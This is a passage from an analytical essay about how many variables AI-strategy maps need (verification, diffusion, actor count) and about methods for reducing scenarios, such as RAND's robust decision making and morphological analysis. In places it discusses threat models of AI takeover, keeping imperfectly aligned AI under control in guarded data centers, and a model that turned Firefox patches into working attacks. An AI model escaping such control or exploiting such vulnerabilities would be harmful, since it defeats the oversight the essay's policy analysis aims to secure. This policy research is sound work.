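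Lead size could capture much of what actor count adds if the map recorded the leader's distance from every rival instead of only the nearest. A leader might be 12 months ahead of one project, 13 ahead of another and 14 ahead of a third. The usual lead size is the smallest of these numbers, and actor count is how many of them fall below some cutoff.

Even the full list leaves out how the actors relate to each other. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Hua and Belfield of how well EU competition law would work under different AI scenarios. They treat the number of actors with comparable capabilities as one variable, and whether those actors are companies or states, and compete or cooperate, as another. Five allied laboratories may be much easier to deal with than one hostile state. A mapmaker who adds actor count without relationships may learn less from it than expected.

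For a government, the number of actors is also partly a choice. Kokotajlo's plan would let several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability so that no project builds an overwhelming lead. This protects against a takeover by one company or state, but it also lets more actors cause a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose. If offense has the advantage, the plan is safe only when each country can see what the others are doing.

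### Verification

When the lead is small, takeoff is fast and offense has the advantage, the advice in the eight-cell map is to agree to slow down before takeoff begins. Whether that is good advice depends on what each party expects the other to do.

Suppose two parties face these invented payoffs. If both slow down, each gets 10 units. If both continue, each gets −10. A party that slows down while its rival secretly continues gets −20, and a party that continues while its rival slows down gets 5. If a party thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will comply, slowing down is worth −5 and continuing is worth −2.5, so it continues. If it thinks the chance is 90%, slowing down is worth 7 and continuing is worth 3.5, so it slows down. The tipping point is a two-thirds chance of compliance. The lead, the speed of takeoff and the offense–defense balance are the same in both cases.

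Verification can move the parties past that point. Inspections show each side that the other has complied so far. They also discourage cheating, because a party that expects to be caught also expects the other to stop complying in return.

If nobody can check compliance, the small lead still rules out a decisive act, so the parties can either race or find something they can agree on anyway. They might limit the construction of very large data centers, which satellites can see. The remaining time would probably be best spent on research into better inspection methods. For a funder, this recommendation is very different from "support a treaty", and it can't be derived from a map that leaves out verification.

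*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into smaller goals, starting from a distinction used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities and checks that countries' declarations are both correct and complete. For AI, a declaration would be correct if the declared data centers were doing what their owners say, and complete if there were no undeclared ones.

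Checking that declarations are complete looks easier than checking that they are correct. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centers that countries could declare. Correctness is difficult to check because the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a prohibited model, and an inspector has to tell which they are doing without learning the owner's trade secrets or military uses. The remaining 1% could matter more over time if better algorithms allow dangerous training on fewer chips.

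Whether verification works also depends on takeoff speed. Inspectors who usually need six months to discover a secret project may be good enough in a slow takeoff, where six months of cheating gives a modest advantage. In a fast takeoff, the cheater may by then be too far ahead for anyone to respond. So a "yes" in the verification column has to mean that inspectors can detect cheating quickly enough for the takeoff in that row.

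None of the three usual variables covers verification. Political will, which Greenblatt's plans use, comes closer. A government that badly wants an agreement will accept more intrusive inspections, and reliable inspections make a government more willing to sign. But two governments could sincerely want an international halt and still refuse it because neither could check the other. In an interview published by the Center for Humane Technology, the policy researcher Tim Fist says that a coordinated slowdown needs some way to verify that everyone follows the same rules. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make verification a key part of their proposed international halt because the parties don't trust each other.

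If a map leaves out verification, the implicit default is that the parties can detect cheating, which doesn't describe the situation in late 2026. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss approaches based on oversight, technical proofs and the computing infrastructure itself. They say the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing.

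US-China diplomacy has not reached the point of needing verification methods. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models and to alert each other to serious incidents. Neither step limits AI development in a way that would need verifying. Bessent later reported that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

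### Diffusion

Suppose a leader is a year ahead of its rivals and needs nine months to prepare a decisive act. If the rivals have to develop the capability themselves, the leader finishes three months before they catch up. If they can steal or copy its work and catch up in four months, they do so five months before the leader is ready. In that case the leader should have followed the map's advice for a small lead, although it thought it was in a cell with a large one.

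In this case, diffusion matters only through its effect on lead size. A mapmaker could define lead size as the time until anyone else has the capability by any route, including theft, and would then need no separate variable for diffusion. Readers would instead consider diffusion when estimating the lead. This is probably the best treatment of this case, and critics who cite it as an argument for a seventh variable are counting the same effect twice.

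But diffusion has two effects that lead size doesn't cover, however carefully one defines it. One is that a capability can reach people who aren't running an AI project, whereas lead size measures the distance to the next project. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its parameters and run it, including criminals and small states.

This changes the advice in the cell with a small lead, a slow takeoff and an advantage for offense, where the map recommends binding limits on the most dangerous capabilities. If those capabilities stay inside a few laboratories, limiting those laboratories may be enough. If anyone can obtain them half a year later, the limits provide only half a year, which governments need to spend preparing defenses.

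One of the reports collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Limits on the leading American laboratories would not have prevented this, but faster delivery of updates would have left less time for an attack.

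The other effect is that a rival who copies the leader slows down when the leader does. This effect is behind the AI2040 roadmap's advice on slowing early. Suppose the leader works at half speed for a year. If its rival develops everything independently, the leader loses six months of its lead. If four fifths of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader, the rival slows to 60% of its earlier speed, and the leader loses a little over one month. The lead at the start is the same in both cases, so they look identical on a map that records only that lead.

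People who disagree about whether a laboratory or country should slow down alone often disagree about diffusion. Tristan Harris, in the Center for Humane Technology interview, relays a concern from Anthropic that a laboratory that slows down while China does not is just giving up its lead. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress. Either position can be right, depending on how much American advances speed up Chinese ones.

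In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with its October 2025 estimate of about three months. The lag is somewhat longer on tests of hacking ability. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind. AISI's earlier internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months.

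These figures compare only models that developers have released. A laboratory's lead may be longer if it keeps its best model private, or much shorter if that model is stolen. Still, four of the eight cells assume that a large lead will last long enough to use, and a mapmaker who means a lead of a year should explain why it won't shrink to a few months.

### The parameters outside the two-axis table

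Some of the best evidence that small maps need more variables comes from people who publish them. The nine parameters that the paper behind the two-axis table leaves to its text fall into four groups:

- International conditions: whether the major AI powers can deal with each other in good faith, and how strongly AI favors offense.
- Spread and concentration of AI: how fast the technology diffuses, and how likely a centralized AI project is to become corrupted.
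- Quality of institutions: how far to trust laboratories' safety commitments, whether regulators would write effective rules, and whether large institutions can solve scientific problems that give no clear feedback.
- Warnings: whether visible failures would come before a catastrophe, and whether they would make governments slow AI down.

Some of these variables change the paper's advice. For example, the paper argues that if AI technology spreads easily, no state may gain a strong advantage, and ordinary deterrence could prevent conflict without strong international agreements. If it spreads slowly compared with the speed of takeoff, there may be large gaps between the leading projects and strong pressure to race, which makes agreements more necessary. A reader who knows only the timeline and the difficulty of alignment can't tell which case applies. The paper also argues that a moratorium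 becomes more attractive where nobody trusts military and security decision-makers to run a national AI project.

This only partly supports adding the four variables in this section. Diffusion is on the list, and alignment difficulty is already in the table. Verification isn't on the list, although the paper says elsewhere that a moratorium can't work without effective verification. Actor count is also missing, apart from a remark that the number of bad actors affects how strict regulation should be. The paper shows that two variables are too few to justify its own advice, but it doesn't single out these four as the ones to add.

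Leaving the complications to the text works for a careful reader, but people are more likely to share a table than the text around it. A minister who sees only the table has no reason to suspect that the advice would change if AI spread more slowly.

### Why stop at seven?

If every omitted variable brings a hidden assumption, then a map with seven variables has hidden assumptions too, because it omits an eighth, a ninth and so on. No map can include every variable, so the argument from implicit defaults would count equally against all maps and give no reason to prefer seven variables to three.

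Each new variable still has to pass the decision test, and public opinion, for example, fails it. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. That opinion may eventually make the US government willing to sign an agreement. But once a reader knows whether the government is willing, the poll adds nothing to the choice of strategy, so public opinion doesn't need its own place on the map.

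The decision test gives a reason to stop adding variables, but not to stop at seven. It rules out public opinion only because political will already covers it, and political will is not among the seven. The risk that a centralized project becomes corrupted also passes the test. Even if the leader's AI is perfectly obedient, a decisive act by a leader who would abuse the power is a terrible outcome, so the advice in the first cell changes. A leader will rarely admit this about itself, but a funder or a foreign government has to consider it. Critics who apply their own test consistently may end up with eight or nine variables, or with fewer than seven if they fold most of diffusion into lead size.

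The test can also reject variables that matter. The two parameters about warnings are whether a visible failure will occur and whether governments would respond to one. Each affects the choice of strategy only if the answer to the other is "yes", so a mapmaker who tests each while assuming "no" for the other will leave both out.

Together, however, they can change the advice in the cell with a small lead, a fast takeoff and an advantage for offense. If a visible failure is likely and governments would respond to it in time, diplomats can prepare an agreement now that takes effect after the failure. Otherwise, the agreement has to be in force before anything goes wrong. The mapmaker can avoid the mistake by combining the two parameters into one, which is whether governments will see a failure early enough, and take it seriously enough, to slow down in time.

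## The case for a large analysis with short advice

To find variables that matter only in combination, like the two about warnings, a mapmaker has to test far more combinations than a minister will read. The mapmaker can study seven variables, or seventeen, and then report only the two that matter for the decision at hand. A large analysis with short advice can therefore satisfy many of the arguments for a small map, which are about the reader having to remember the advice and estimate every variable in it, as well as many of the arguments for a fuller map, which are about the mapmaker going wrong by leaving something out.

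### Running the analysis backward

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, do this with a method called robust decision making. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with "predict-then-act" analysis, in which experts settle on a best forecast and choose the plan that does best if the forecast is right. That works when the forecast is accurate and nobody disputes it. Otherwise, people either argue about the forecast instead of the plan, or agree on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Robust decision making is for situations of deep uncertainty, where the parties don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are.

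The analysts work backward from a plan to the futures in which it fails:

1. The decision-makers and analysts list the goals, the options and the uncertain variables.
2. The analysts use a computer model to work out how each option performs under hundreds or thousands of combinations of values.
3. They mark every combination in which an option misses the goals.
4. They look for the few variables whose values separate the failures from the successes. This step is scenario discovery.
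5. The decision-makers revise the option to deal with those failures, and the analysts test it again. They stop when the remaining failures would cost too much to remove.

The company directors in Phillips's example did something similar by hand when they made their assumptions more pessimistic until the old product came out ahead. A computer can vary all the assumptions at once, so it can also find failures that happen only when several things go wrong together.

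RAND found one such failure in its work for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan was to meet growing demand with 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and it ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases that combined different assumptions about six uncertain factors. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases.

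Only three of the six factors defined the failures, and the changes in them had to happen together. Precipitation had to fall by at least 10%, the amount seeping into the region's aquifers had to fall by at least 3%, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected. Otherwise, the plan did reasonably well, so someone who changed one factor at a time would have missed the problem.

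The agency then compared ways to fix the plan. One was to keep the plan but check every five years whether the gap between projected supply and demand had passed a set limit, and take corrective action if it had. This cut the number of failures to about 30. The agency chose to do this and to expand recycling and the storage of surplus water, which left 25 failures. Adopting every improvement on the list would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out. Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped build support for the plan even among customers who doubted climate change. Those customers could agree that the agency should watch for a shortage without accepting a climate forecast.

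The figure of 120 depends on which assumptions the analysts chose to test, so it doesn't mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing. The comparison between 120 failures and 25 depends on the same choice. The list of three conditions is more reliable because readers can decide for themselves how likely the conditions are.

RAND's other example had many more variables. After the September 11 attacks, Congress passed a law under which the federal government compensates insurers for losses from very large terrorist attacks. In 2007, Congress had to decide whether to renew the law and wanted to know whether renewing it would save taxpayers money. RAND ran its model over thousands of combinations of values for 17 variables. The answer depended mostly on two of them: the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose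 to pay.

The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to the uninsured, and estimated that the law would be costly. Almost any other assumption would have led them to the opposite conclusion. Their assumption worked like an implicit default on a strategy map, and RAND's analysts found it only because they varied something the agencies had fixed. RAND then showed Congress the result with just two axes. Congress renewed the law, though the claim that the analysis contributed significantly to the debate comes from RAND itself.

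### Describing the failures with a few variables

Analysts usually do scenario discovery with an algorithm called PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method. PRIM starts with a "box" that contains every case. A box is a range of values for each variable, such as a lead of 0 to 24 months and one to ten rivals. The algorithm repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side of the box, each time choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining cases. The analyst sets the thickness of the slices. Once PRIM has a good box, it can search the cases outside it for another. Sensitivity measures only rank variables by their influence, but a box also gives the values at which a plan fails.

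Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, lists three measures of a good box. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box. Density is the share of cases inside the box that are failures. Interpretability depends on how many variables the box restricts, since a box that restricts fewer is easier to understand.

Improving one of these measures often worsens another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst tests a plan for a decisive act in 1,000 cases and the plan fails in 200. The analyst could warn the leader with any of three boxes.

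| Variables in the warning | Cases inside the box | Failures inside the box | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 400 | 180 | 45% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty, diffusion | 200 | 150 | 75% | 75% |
| Alignment difficulty, diffusion, actor count | 100 | 90 | 90% | 45% |

The warning with two variables gives 50 false alarms and misses 50 failures, so it is the best of the three if both mistakes are equally bad. But a failed decisive act could be far worse than an unnecessary delay. If a missed failure does ten units of harm and a false alarm does one, the shortest warning is best. Its 220 false alarms and 20 missed failures do 420 units of harm, compared with 550 for two variables and 1,110 for three. In this example, the leader should get the simplest advice because the stakes are high, even though the analyst needed all three variables to find that out.

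The analyst has to make this choice because the PRIM algorithm, as Kwakkel points out, optimizes only for density and leaves coverage and interpretability for later. In a tutorial, EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, PRIM searches 882 cases for the 89 of interest. Its first box contains 45 cases, all of interest, but it restricts six variables and misses almost half of the 89. A minister would get little use out of a warning with six conditions, so the analyst would have to go back to an earlier, less precise box.

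Boxes also fit some failures badly. A leader runs out of time whenever the necessary safety work takes longer than its lead, whether the lead is 3 months or 18. On a graph of the two variables, the boundary between success and failure is a diagonal line, which a box can only approximate because its sides are parallel to the axes. Kwakkel has also helped design artificial test problems for scenario discovery, including some with boundaries misaligned in this way. An analyst can avoid the problem by replacing the two variables with usable lead, but somebody has to think of that variable first.

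### Applying the method to AI strategy

Nobody appears to have published a full analysis of this kind for AI strategy. The closest work, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), recommends robust decision making for AI governance but doesn't carry it out. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what to do if prevention fails. Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would say in advance how they would respond to a set of scenarios. In effect, each would publish its own strategy map, so an analyst wouldn't have to guess how they would behave.

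That guess is the main obstacle to a large analysis. Engineers can model rainfall and aquifers from physical data, but nobody has a comparable model of how China would respond to an American project with a one-year lead. In Green and Armstrong's review, people who forecast decisions in conflicts by thinking through each party's role did little better than chance. If an analyst builds one such judgment into a model and runs it 10,000 times, any mistake in it will affect every result.

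Lempert and colleagues use a model to work out what follows from a set of assumptions, not to make a prediction, so an analyst can vary the rival's behavior too. The rival could negotiate in some runs, race in others and attack in the rest. RAND did this with Congress, trying every level of compensation from 0 to 100%. But Congress only had to choose a percentage, whereas a rival state could do something nobody on the analyst's team has thought of.

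An analyst could also ask experts to judge each combination instead of using a computer model. Morphological analysis would first shorten the list by discarding combinations that contradict themselves. The result would still depend on the experts' judgment, but readers could see every assumption and reject the ones they found implausible.

*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) describes the method as a way to analyze many scenarios and many objectives. This suits AI strategy well because an analyst could report separately how often a plan ends in an AI takeover and how often it leaves one government with too much power. People who disagree about which outcome is worse could then use the same results.

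Regular checks, the water agency's most effective change, would be harder to copy. Mengesha warns that live indicators decay into occasional check-ins without sustained funding and skilled staff. A misplaced warning threshold also does harm, because false alarms make people ignore it and missed alarms let the damage grow. The water agency could check every five years, but a leading AI project could lose its whole lead in a few months.

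### Actions that work under many conditions

Some planners don't want a map. They look for actions that would help in most of its cells, so it matters less which cell the world is in. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2023) collects more than 110 strategies that people in different fields use to deal with uncertainty, such as several layers of defense, contingency plans and designs that are easy to change later. None of these strategies requires a precise forecast. The project began with interviews in which experts on counterterrorism and electrical engineering described very similar strategies. The collection is evidence that practitioners find these strategies useful, but it doesn't measure how well they work.

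*We need breadth first AI safety plans* makes a similar argument about AI. It calls Google's plan, which has eight conditions, depth-first because each step relies on the one before. For example, progress in AI has to be fairly predictable, and Google has to have enough time to develop protections once stronger capabilities appear. Its tests have to reveal dangerous capabilities, and the company has to spend enough of its computing power on alignment instead of something more profitable. If each condition again has a 90% chance of holding, the plan has a 43% chance of working.

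A breadth-first plan combines actions that rely on different conditions. If one action fails because its condition is false, another may still work. If three plans each have an independent 43% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 82%.

That figure is too high if the plans share conditions, as real ones usually do. Suppose all three plans need predictable progress and reliable tests, and each plan's other six conditions are separate. The chance that at least one plan works is about 73%. Adding more plans of the same kind can't raise it above 81%, the chance that both shared conditions hold. A planner should therefore look first for actions that work even if progress is sudden or the tests are unreliable.

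The post also recommends focusing on the paths that depend on the fewest conditions. By its count, the best is the "Off Switch and Halt" strategy that Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher favor in a report on four possible futures. But the number of conditions can mislead. A plan that needs one condition with a 30% chance is worse than Google's plan with eight conditions at 90% each. A halt requires rival governments to agree, which may be much less likely than any condition on Google's list. The post concedes in a footnote that what matters is the probability that all the conditions hold.

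A more serious problem is that an action that helps in every case may help only a little in each. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% in every case. A rule that makes companies publish their safety tests lowers the risk by 2 percentage points in every case. Research on inspecting data centers lowers it by 20 points in the quarter of cases where governments want a treaty and does nothing in the rest. The research is the better choice because it lowers the risk by 5 points on average.

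Whether the publication rule counts as robust depends on the definition of failure. If an action fails when it leaves the risk above 40%, the rule fails in every case and the research in three quarters of them. If it fails only when it has no effect, the rule never fails. The water agency could define failure by cost, but people who disagree about how much risk from AI is acceptable will disagree about which actions are robust.

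### One plan in detail

Writing a single scenario is another way to give advice without a map. The AI Futures Project did this in *AI 2040*, following its Plan A year by year. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the scenario has six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who also worked on the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote small parts of the new one, sets out its main assumptions besides a wise American government:

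- China accepts joint regulation because it shares American fears and, as the country that is behind, would gain from an enforced tie.
- The two countries can find about 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centers that both can inspect.
- People can keep AI systems about as capable as the best human experts under control in guarded data centers, even if the systems are not fully aligned.

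The authors had to consider how long an agreement could last, which a cell marked "global moratorium" does not specify. They see three main dangers in going too slowly. Governments may abandon the agreement, as they have abandoned several arms control treaties. Either side may hide the remaining 1.5% of its chips, and the authors calculate that a secret project using them would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Finally, chips and algorithms will keep improving until a small, easily hidden cluster can train a dangerous system. They therefore advise slowing down but finishing the necessary safety work within a decade or two.

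A story may also reach decision-makers more easily than a table. Axios reports that US Vice President JD Vance read the scenario *AI 2027*, though that doesn't mean he followed its advice.

A single scenario covers only one combination of conditions. If inspectors found 90% of the chips instead of 98.5%, a secret project could have almost seven times as much computing power. The safe period would presumably be shorter. A reader who knows only the main story can't tell whether the plan would still work.

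Robust decision making could help here, because it starts with a plan and looks for the conditions under which the plan fails. An analyst could vary the share of chips that inspectors find, the chance that China cheats and the level of capability at which control fails. Much of the first step is already done, because the scenario describes its option in unusual detail, whereas "cooperate internationally" is much too vague to test this way.

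### Keeping other strategies available

A decision-maker who doesn't know the right cell can also choose a strategy that is easy to abandon. The paper behind Convergence Analysis's two-axis table argues that cooperative development is one. Governments that begin with it can move toward a moratorium by gradually tightening the rules on the most advanced models, or switch to strategic advantage if cooperation fails. Leaving strategic advantage is much harder, because the race it starts is difficult to stop and rivals have less reason to trust the country that started it. A moratorium can turn into cooperative development, but the paper considers a switch from a moratorium to strategic advantage infeasible. It suggests cooperative development as a sensible default under uncertainty, if circumstances allow it.

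The payoffs used earlier for a decisive act show how much this flexibility can matter. With 60 units for acting with a trustworthy AI, −100 for acting with an untrustworthy one and 10 for negotiating, the threshold for acting was a 69% chance that the AI was trustworthy. Suppose the leader can instead negotiate first, learn whether the AI is trustworthy, and act later if it is. Waiting uses up part of the lead, so the later act is worth only 40. The leader should then act immediately only if the chance that the AI is trustworthy is above 85%. If the leader has only an even chance of learning the answer in time, the threshold is 76%.

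The leader therefore has a reason to wait even when acting looks better than negotiating permanently. But waiting helps only if the leader learns something useful before it is too late. If the leader will know no more about its AI in a year than it does today, waiting only shortens its lead.

The switch from cooperative development to strategic advantage may also be harder than the paper suggests. A leader that cooperates may share its defenses, slow its research and let others catch up, so it may no longer be ahead when it decides to act alone. The paper does warn that cooperating with a state that acts in bad faith would probably erode the leader's advantage. The switch to a moratorium, made by tightening the rules, is easier to keep available because it doesn't require a lead.

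Governments may also change strategy without deciding to. If the leading projects are all in one country and there is no international coordination, national cooperative development could, according to the paper, become strategic advantage in practice. This is more likely if the government ends up controlling the technology that its partnerships with companies produce. A government that wants to keep its options open would have to negotiate with other countries before its rivals conclude that the race has started. The paper rules out cooperative development on very short timelines because the incentives to race or defect are too strong.

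## How fast the combinations multiply and how many can be removed

The usual objection to a map with many variables is that it has too many combinations for anyone to use. Three yes/no variables give 8 cells, and seven give 128. If each variable can also take a middle value, three variables give 27 cells and seven give 2,187. Adding a middle value to all seven therefore enlarges the map slightly more than adding four new yes/no variables, which would give 2,048 cells.

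A funder who prepares for several cells at once also needs to know how likely each one is. With seven yes/no variables, that takes 127 probabilities, since all 128 must add up to 1. Nobody can supply these by judgment, because the average cell has a probability below 1% and experts can't reliably tell 0.5% from 1%.

If the seven variables were independent, 7 probabilities would be enough, one for each variable. If they interacted only in pairs, the funder would need 28 numbers, one for each variable and one for each of the 21 pairs. A panel of experts could estimate 28 numbers, but those numbers would leave out any connection that appears only when three variables are considered together.

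### Judging pairs instead of combinations

Planners who work with many variables often use general morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed. According to Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, analysts state the problem, break it into variables, and list each variable's possible values. They then discard combinations that contradict themselves and study the rest.

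Analysts use a consistency check to find the contradictions. If two values can't occur together, no combination containing both is possible, so they only have to judge pairs of values. Seven variables form 21 pairs, and with three values per variable, each pair of variables has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values. That makes 189 pairs to judge instead of 2,187 combinations.

| Variables | Cells, two values each | Cells, three values each | Pair judgments, three values each |
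|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 27 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 90 |
| 7 | 128 | 2,187 | 189 |
| 9 | 512 | 19,683 | 324 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 4,782,969 | 819 |

Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, distinguishes three reasons for excluding a pair. Some pairs are logically contradictory. In a Swedish study of bomb shelters, for example, the state could not build only in the largest cities and also give everyone a shelter of the same quality. Other pairs conflict with what people know about the world, such as reducing the risk from earthquakes by preventing them. Others are possible but undesirable. Swedish fire chiefs said that a rescue service could have specialized equipment without trained staff, but that this would be bad policy.

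Only the first two reasons concern what can happen. Ritchey (2022) says in a later overview, *General Morphological Analysis*, that analysts should use exclusions of the third kind with care and label them clearly. Otherwise a reader may mistake a world the analysts disliked for one that can't exist.

According to Ritchey's 2015 paper, between 1% and 10% of the combinations survive the check in most models, but far more often survive in models of the long-term future, because it is hard to rule out distant developments with confidence.

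Maps of AI strategy have the same difficulty. Among the seven variables discussed so far, only one pair of values looks contradictory. If lead size already counts theft and copying, a leader can't have a large lead while its capabilities quickly reach its rivals. Excluding that pair removes a quarter of the 128 cells and leaves 96.

The other connections, such as the one between hard alignment and an advantage for offense, are only tendencies, so a consistency check has to keep the worlds that don't follow them, even if those worlds are unlikely.

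A few strict connections could make the map small. If the seven variables formed a chain in which a "yes" on one always meant a "yes" on the next, six exclusions would cut 128 cells to 8, and a reader would only need to know where the first "yes" came, if any. Nobody has shown that the variables of AI strategy are connected this tightly.

### Fifteen million combinations and four scenarios

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) applied a version of morphological analysis to AI risk. They described the future with 14 dimensions, including takeoff speed, diffusion, race dynamics, international governance and the region where advanced AI first appears, each with three or four possible conditions. They report 47 conditions in all, but their calculation uses 46, which gives 15,116,544 combinations.

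They then surveyed AI researchers, risk analysts and people recruited through AI safety forums and conferences. The likelihood survey drew 79 responses, and the impact survey drew 42. Respondents rated each condition separately. On a scale of 0 to 1, a fast takeoff had the highest impact, 0.88, but a likelihood of only 0.45. An arms race scored 0.86 for impact and 0.67 for likelihood.

Ritchey's method asks experts whether each pair of conditions could occur together, but they averaged the two conditions' ratings instead. An arms race (0.67) and strong international governance (0.43) would therefore get a joint likelihood of 0.55. The average would be the same even if the two were incompatible. It is also higher than the rating for strong governance alone, although two conditions can't be more likely to occur together than the less likely one is to occur at all.

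After removing pairs that they considered redundant or inconsistent, they had 1,120 left. They sorted these with a clustering algorithm, which puts items with similar scores into the same group. The user of this algorithm chooses the number of groups. They chose four, and wrote a scenario for each:

- *Balancing Act*: countries turn inward, AI advances slowly, and powerful systems are more than 40 years away.
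- *Accelerating Change*: large Western companies compete, and the technology changes faster than institutions can manage. Advanced AI arrives in 20 to 40 years.
- *Shadow Intelligent Networks*: general abilities emerge from many connected systems of limited capability, also in 20 to 40 years.
- *Emergence*: a secretive, centralized project outside the West achieves a fast takeoff within 20 years, during an arms race.

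These scenarios cover a wide range of outcomes, but the only fast takeoff happens outside the West, even though respondents rated the US and Europe as the most likely place for advanced AI to appear, at 0.78. An American official preparing for a fast takeoff led by an American company would find no scenario about it. That combination is missing because the method sorted conditions by their scores, not because anyone judged it impossible.

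### From 25 parameters to five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has published a much more detailed account of how it reduced the number of combinations. To develop scenarios of advanced AI that policymakers could use, its staff started with 25 parameters, each a yes/no statement about the world, which give more than 33 million combinations.

They chose the 25 parameters because a change in any of them would alter major decisions, such as where to invest billions or what to put in an international agreement. They then kept nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible. They dropped "upstream" parameters, which matter mainly because they influence the core ones, and "downstream" parameters, which mostly follow from the core ones. Public backlash was upstream because it matters mainly because it could stop AI development or make a treaty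 more likely. Job losses were downstream because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

The nine core parameters are:

- AI agents can reliably do common multi-step office tasks.
- AI can make AI research at least three times faster.
- Guardrails prevent large-scale misuse.
- Someone knows a method of alignment that works even when humans can no longer judge a system's output.
- The leading US developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
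- One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
- Anyone can download a very large model, defined by the amount of computation used to train it.
- The US and China have both launched major projects to beat each other to a decisive advantage.
- At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, China and the EU, have a binding agreement that restricts the most dangerous AI development.

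Cutting the original 25 parameters to nine reduced the number of combinations far more than any later step. Nine yes/no parameters give 512 combinations, each of which stands for 65,536 combinations of the original 25.

The Centre also removed takeoff speed, which the eight-cell map relies on. It treated a sudden takeoff as upstream because such a takeoff mostly raises the chance of misalignment. But on the eight-cell map, takeoff speed can change the best strategy even if alignment goes well. So a variable can fail the Centre's test of causal independence and still belong on a strategy map.

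The staff next looked for pairs and triplets of values to exclude. They list four, and the table groups them so that no two groups share a parameter.

| Parameters | What the Centre excluded | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| Useful agents | Nothing | 2 of 2 |
| Open models, guardrails | Powerful open models without large-scale misuse | 3 of 4 |
| Front-runner, narrow US lead, agreement | A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead without an agreement | 7 of 8 |
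| Automated research, alignment, US–China rivalry | No automated research and no scalable alignment; escalating rivalry without automated research | 5 of 8 |

Because the groups are separate, 2 × 3 × 7 × 5 = 210 combinations remain. The four exclusions remove 302 of the 512 combinations, or 59%, which is much less than the 90% or more that Ritchey considers typical.

Some of those 302 are perfectly possible. The Centre says it left out powerful open models without misuse "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the staff wanted fewer scenarios. (Its notation marks the opposite value for guardrails, which doesn't change the count.)

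The exclusion about alignment is similar. The Centre's reason is that alignment matters less if AI can't automate research. Taken literally, the exclusion removes every world that has neither automated research nor a scalable method of alignment, which was the situation when the staff did the work. They probably meant to treat solved and unsolved alignment as one case in worlds without automated research, which would also leave 210 combinations.

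Without these two exclusions, 336 combinations remain. So the Centre removed 176 combinations because it judged that they could not happen, and another 126 because it judged that they were not worth discussing.

Even the exclusion that looks most like logic contains an assumption. The Centre ruled out combining a developer that is a year ahead of everyone with a US lead over China of less than a year. These contradict each other if the developer is American. But if it is Chinese, the US is behind, so both can be true. The exclusion therefore leaves out the possibility of a large Chinese lead.

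Checking only pairs of variables would not have found this exclusion. The Centre allows a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead to coexist if there is an international agreement, because the front-runner could then be a joint project of many countries. Analysts who judged only pairs would have to keep or remove the combination whether or not there was an agreement. The 28 numbers that describe seven variables interacting in pairs could not represent a three-way connection like this either.

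The staff then sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups by how similar the resulting worlds seemed. They aimed for no more than ten to avoid overwhelming readers. If the printed exclusions are the only ones, they cut the number of combinations by a factor of 2.4, and the grouping cut it by a further factor of 21. The Centre doesn't claim its list of exclusions is complete, but exclusions alone would have had to remove another 200 combinations to leave ten.

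Expert feedback changed the scenarios again. The Centre's *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five: the Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff. Each has more than one ending. The analysis began with 25 parameters, but the paper introduces the scenarios on a chart with two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated its development is. It warns that neither axis is precisely defined.

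### How many scenarios can people use?

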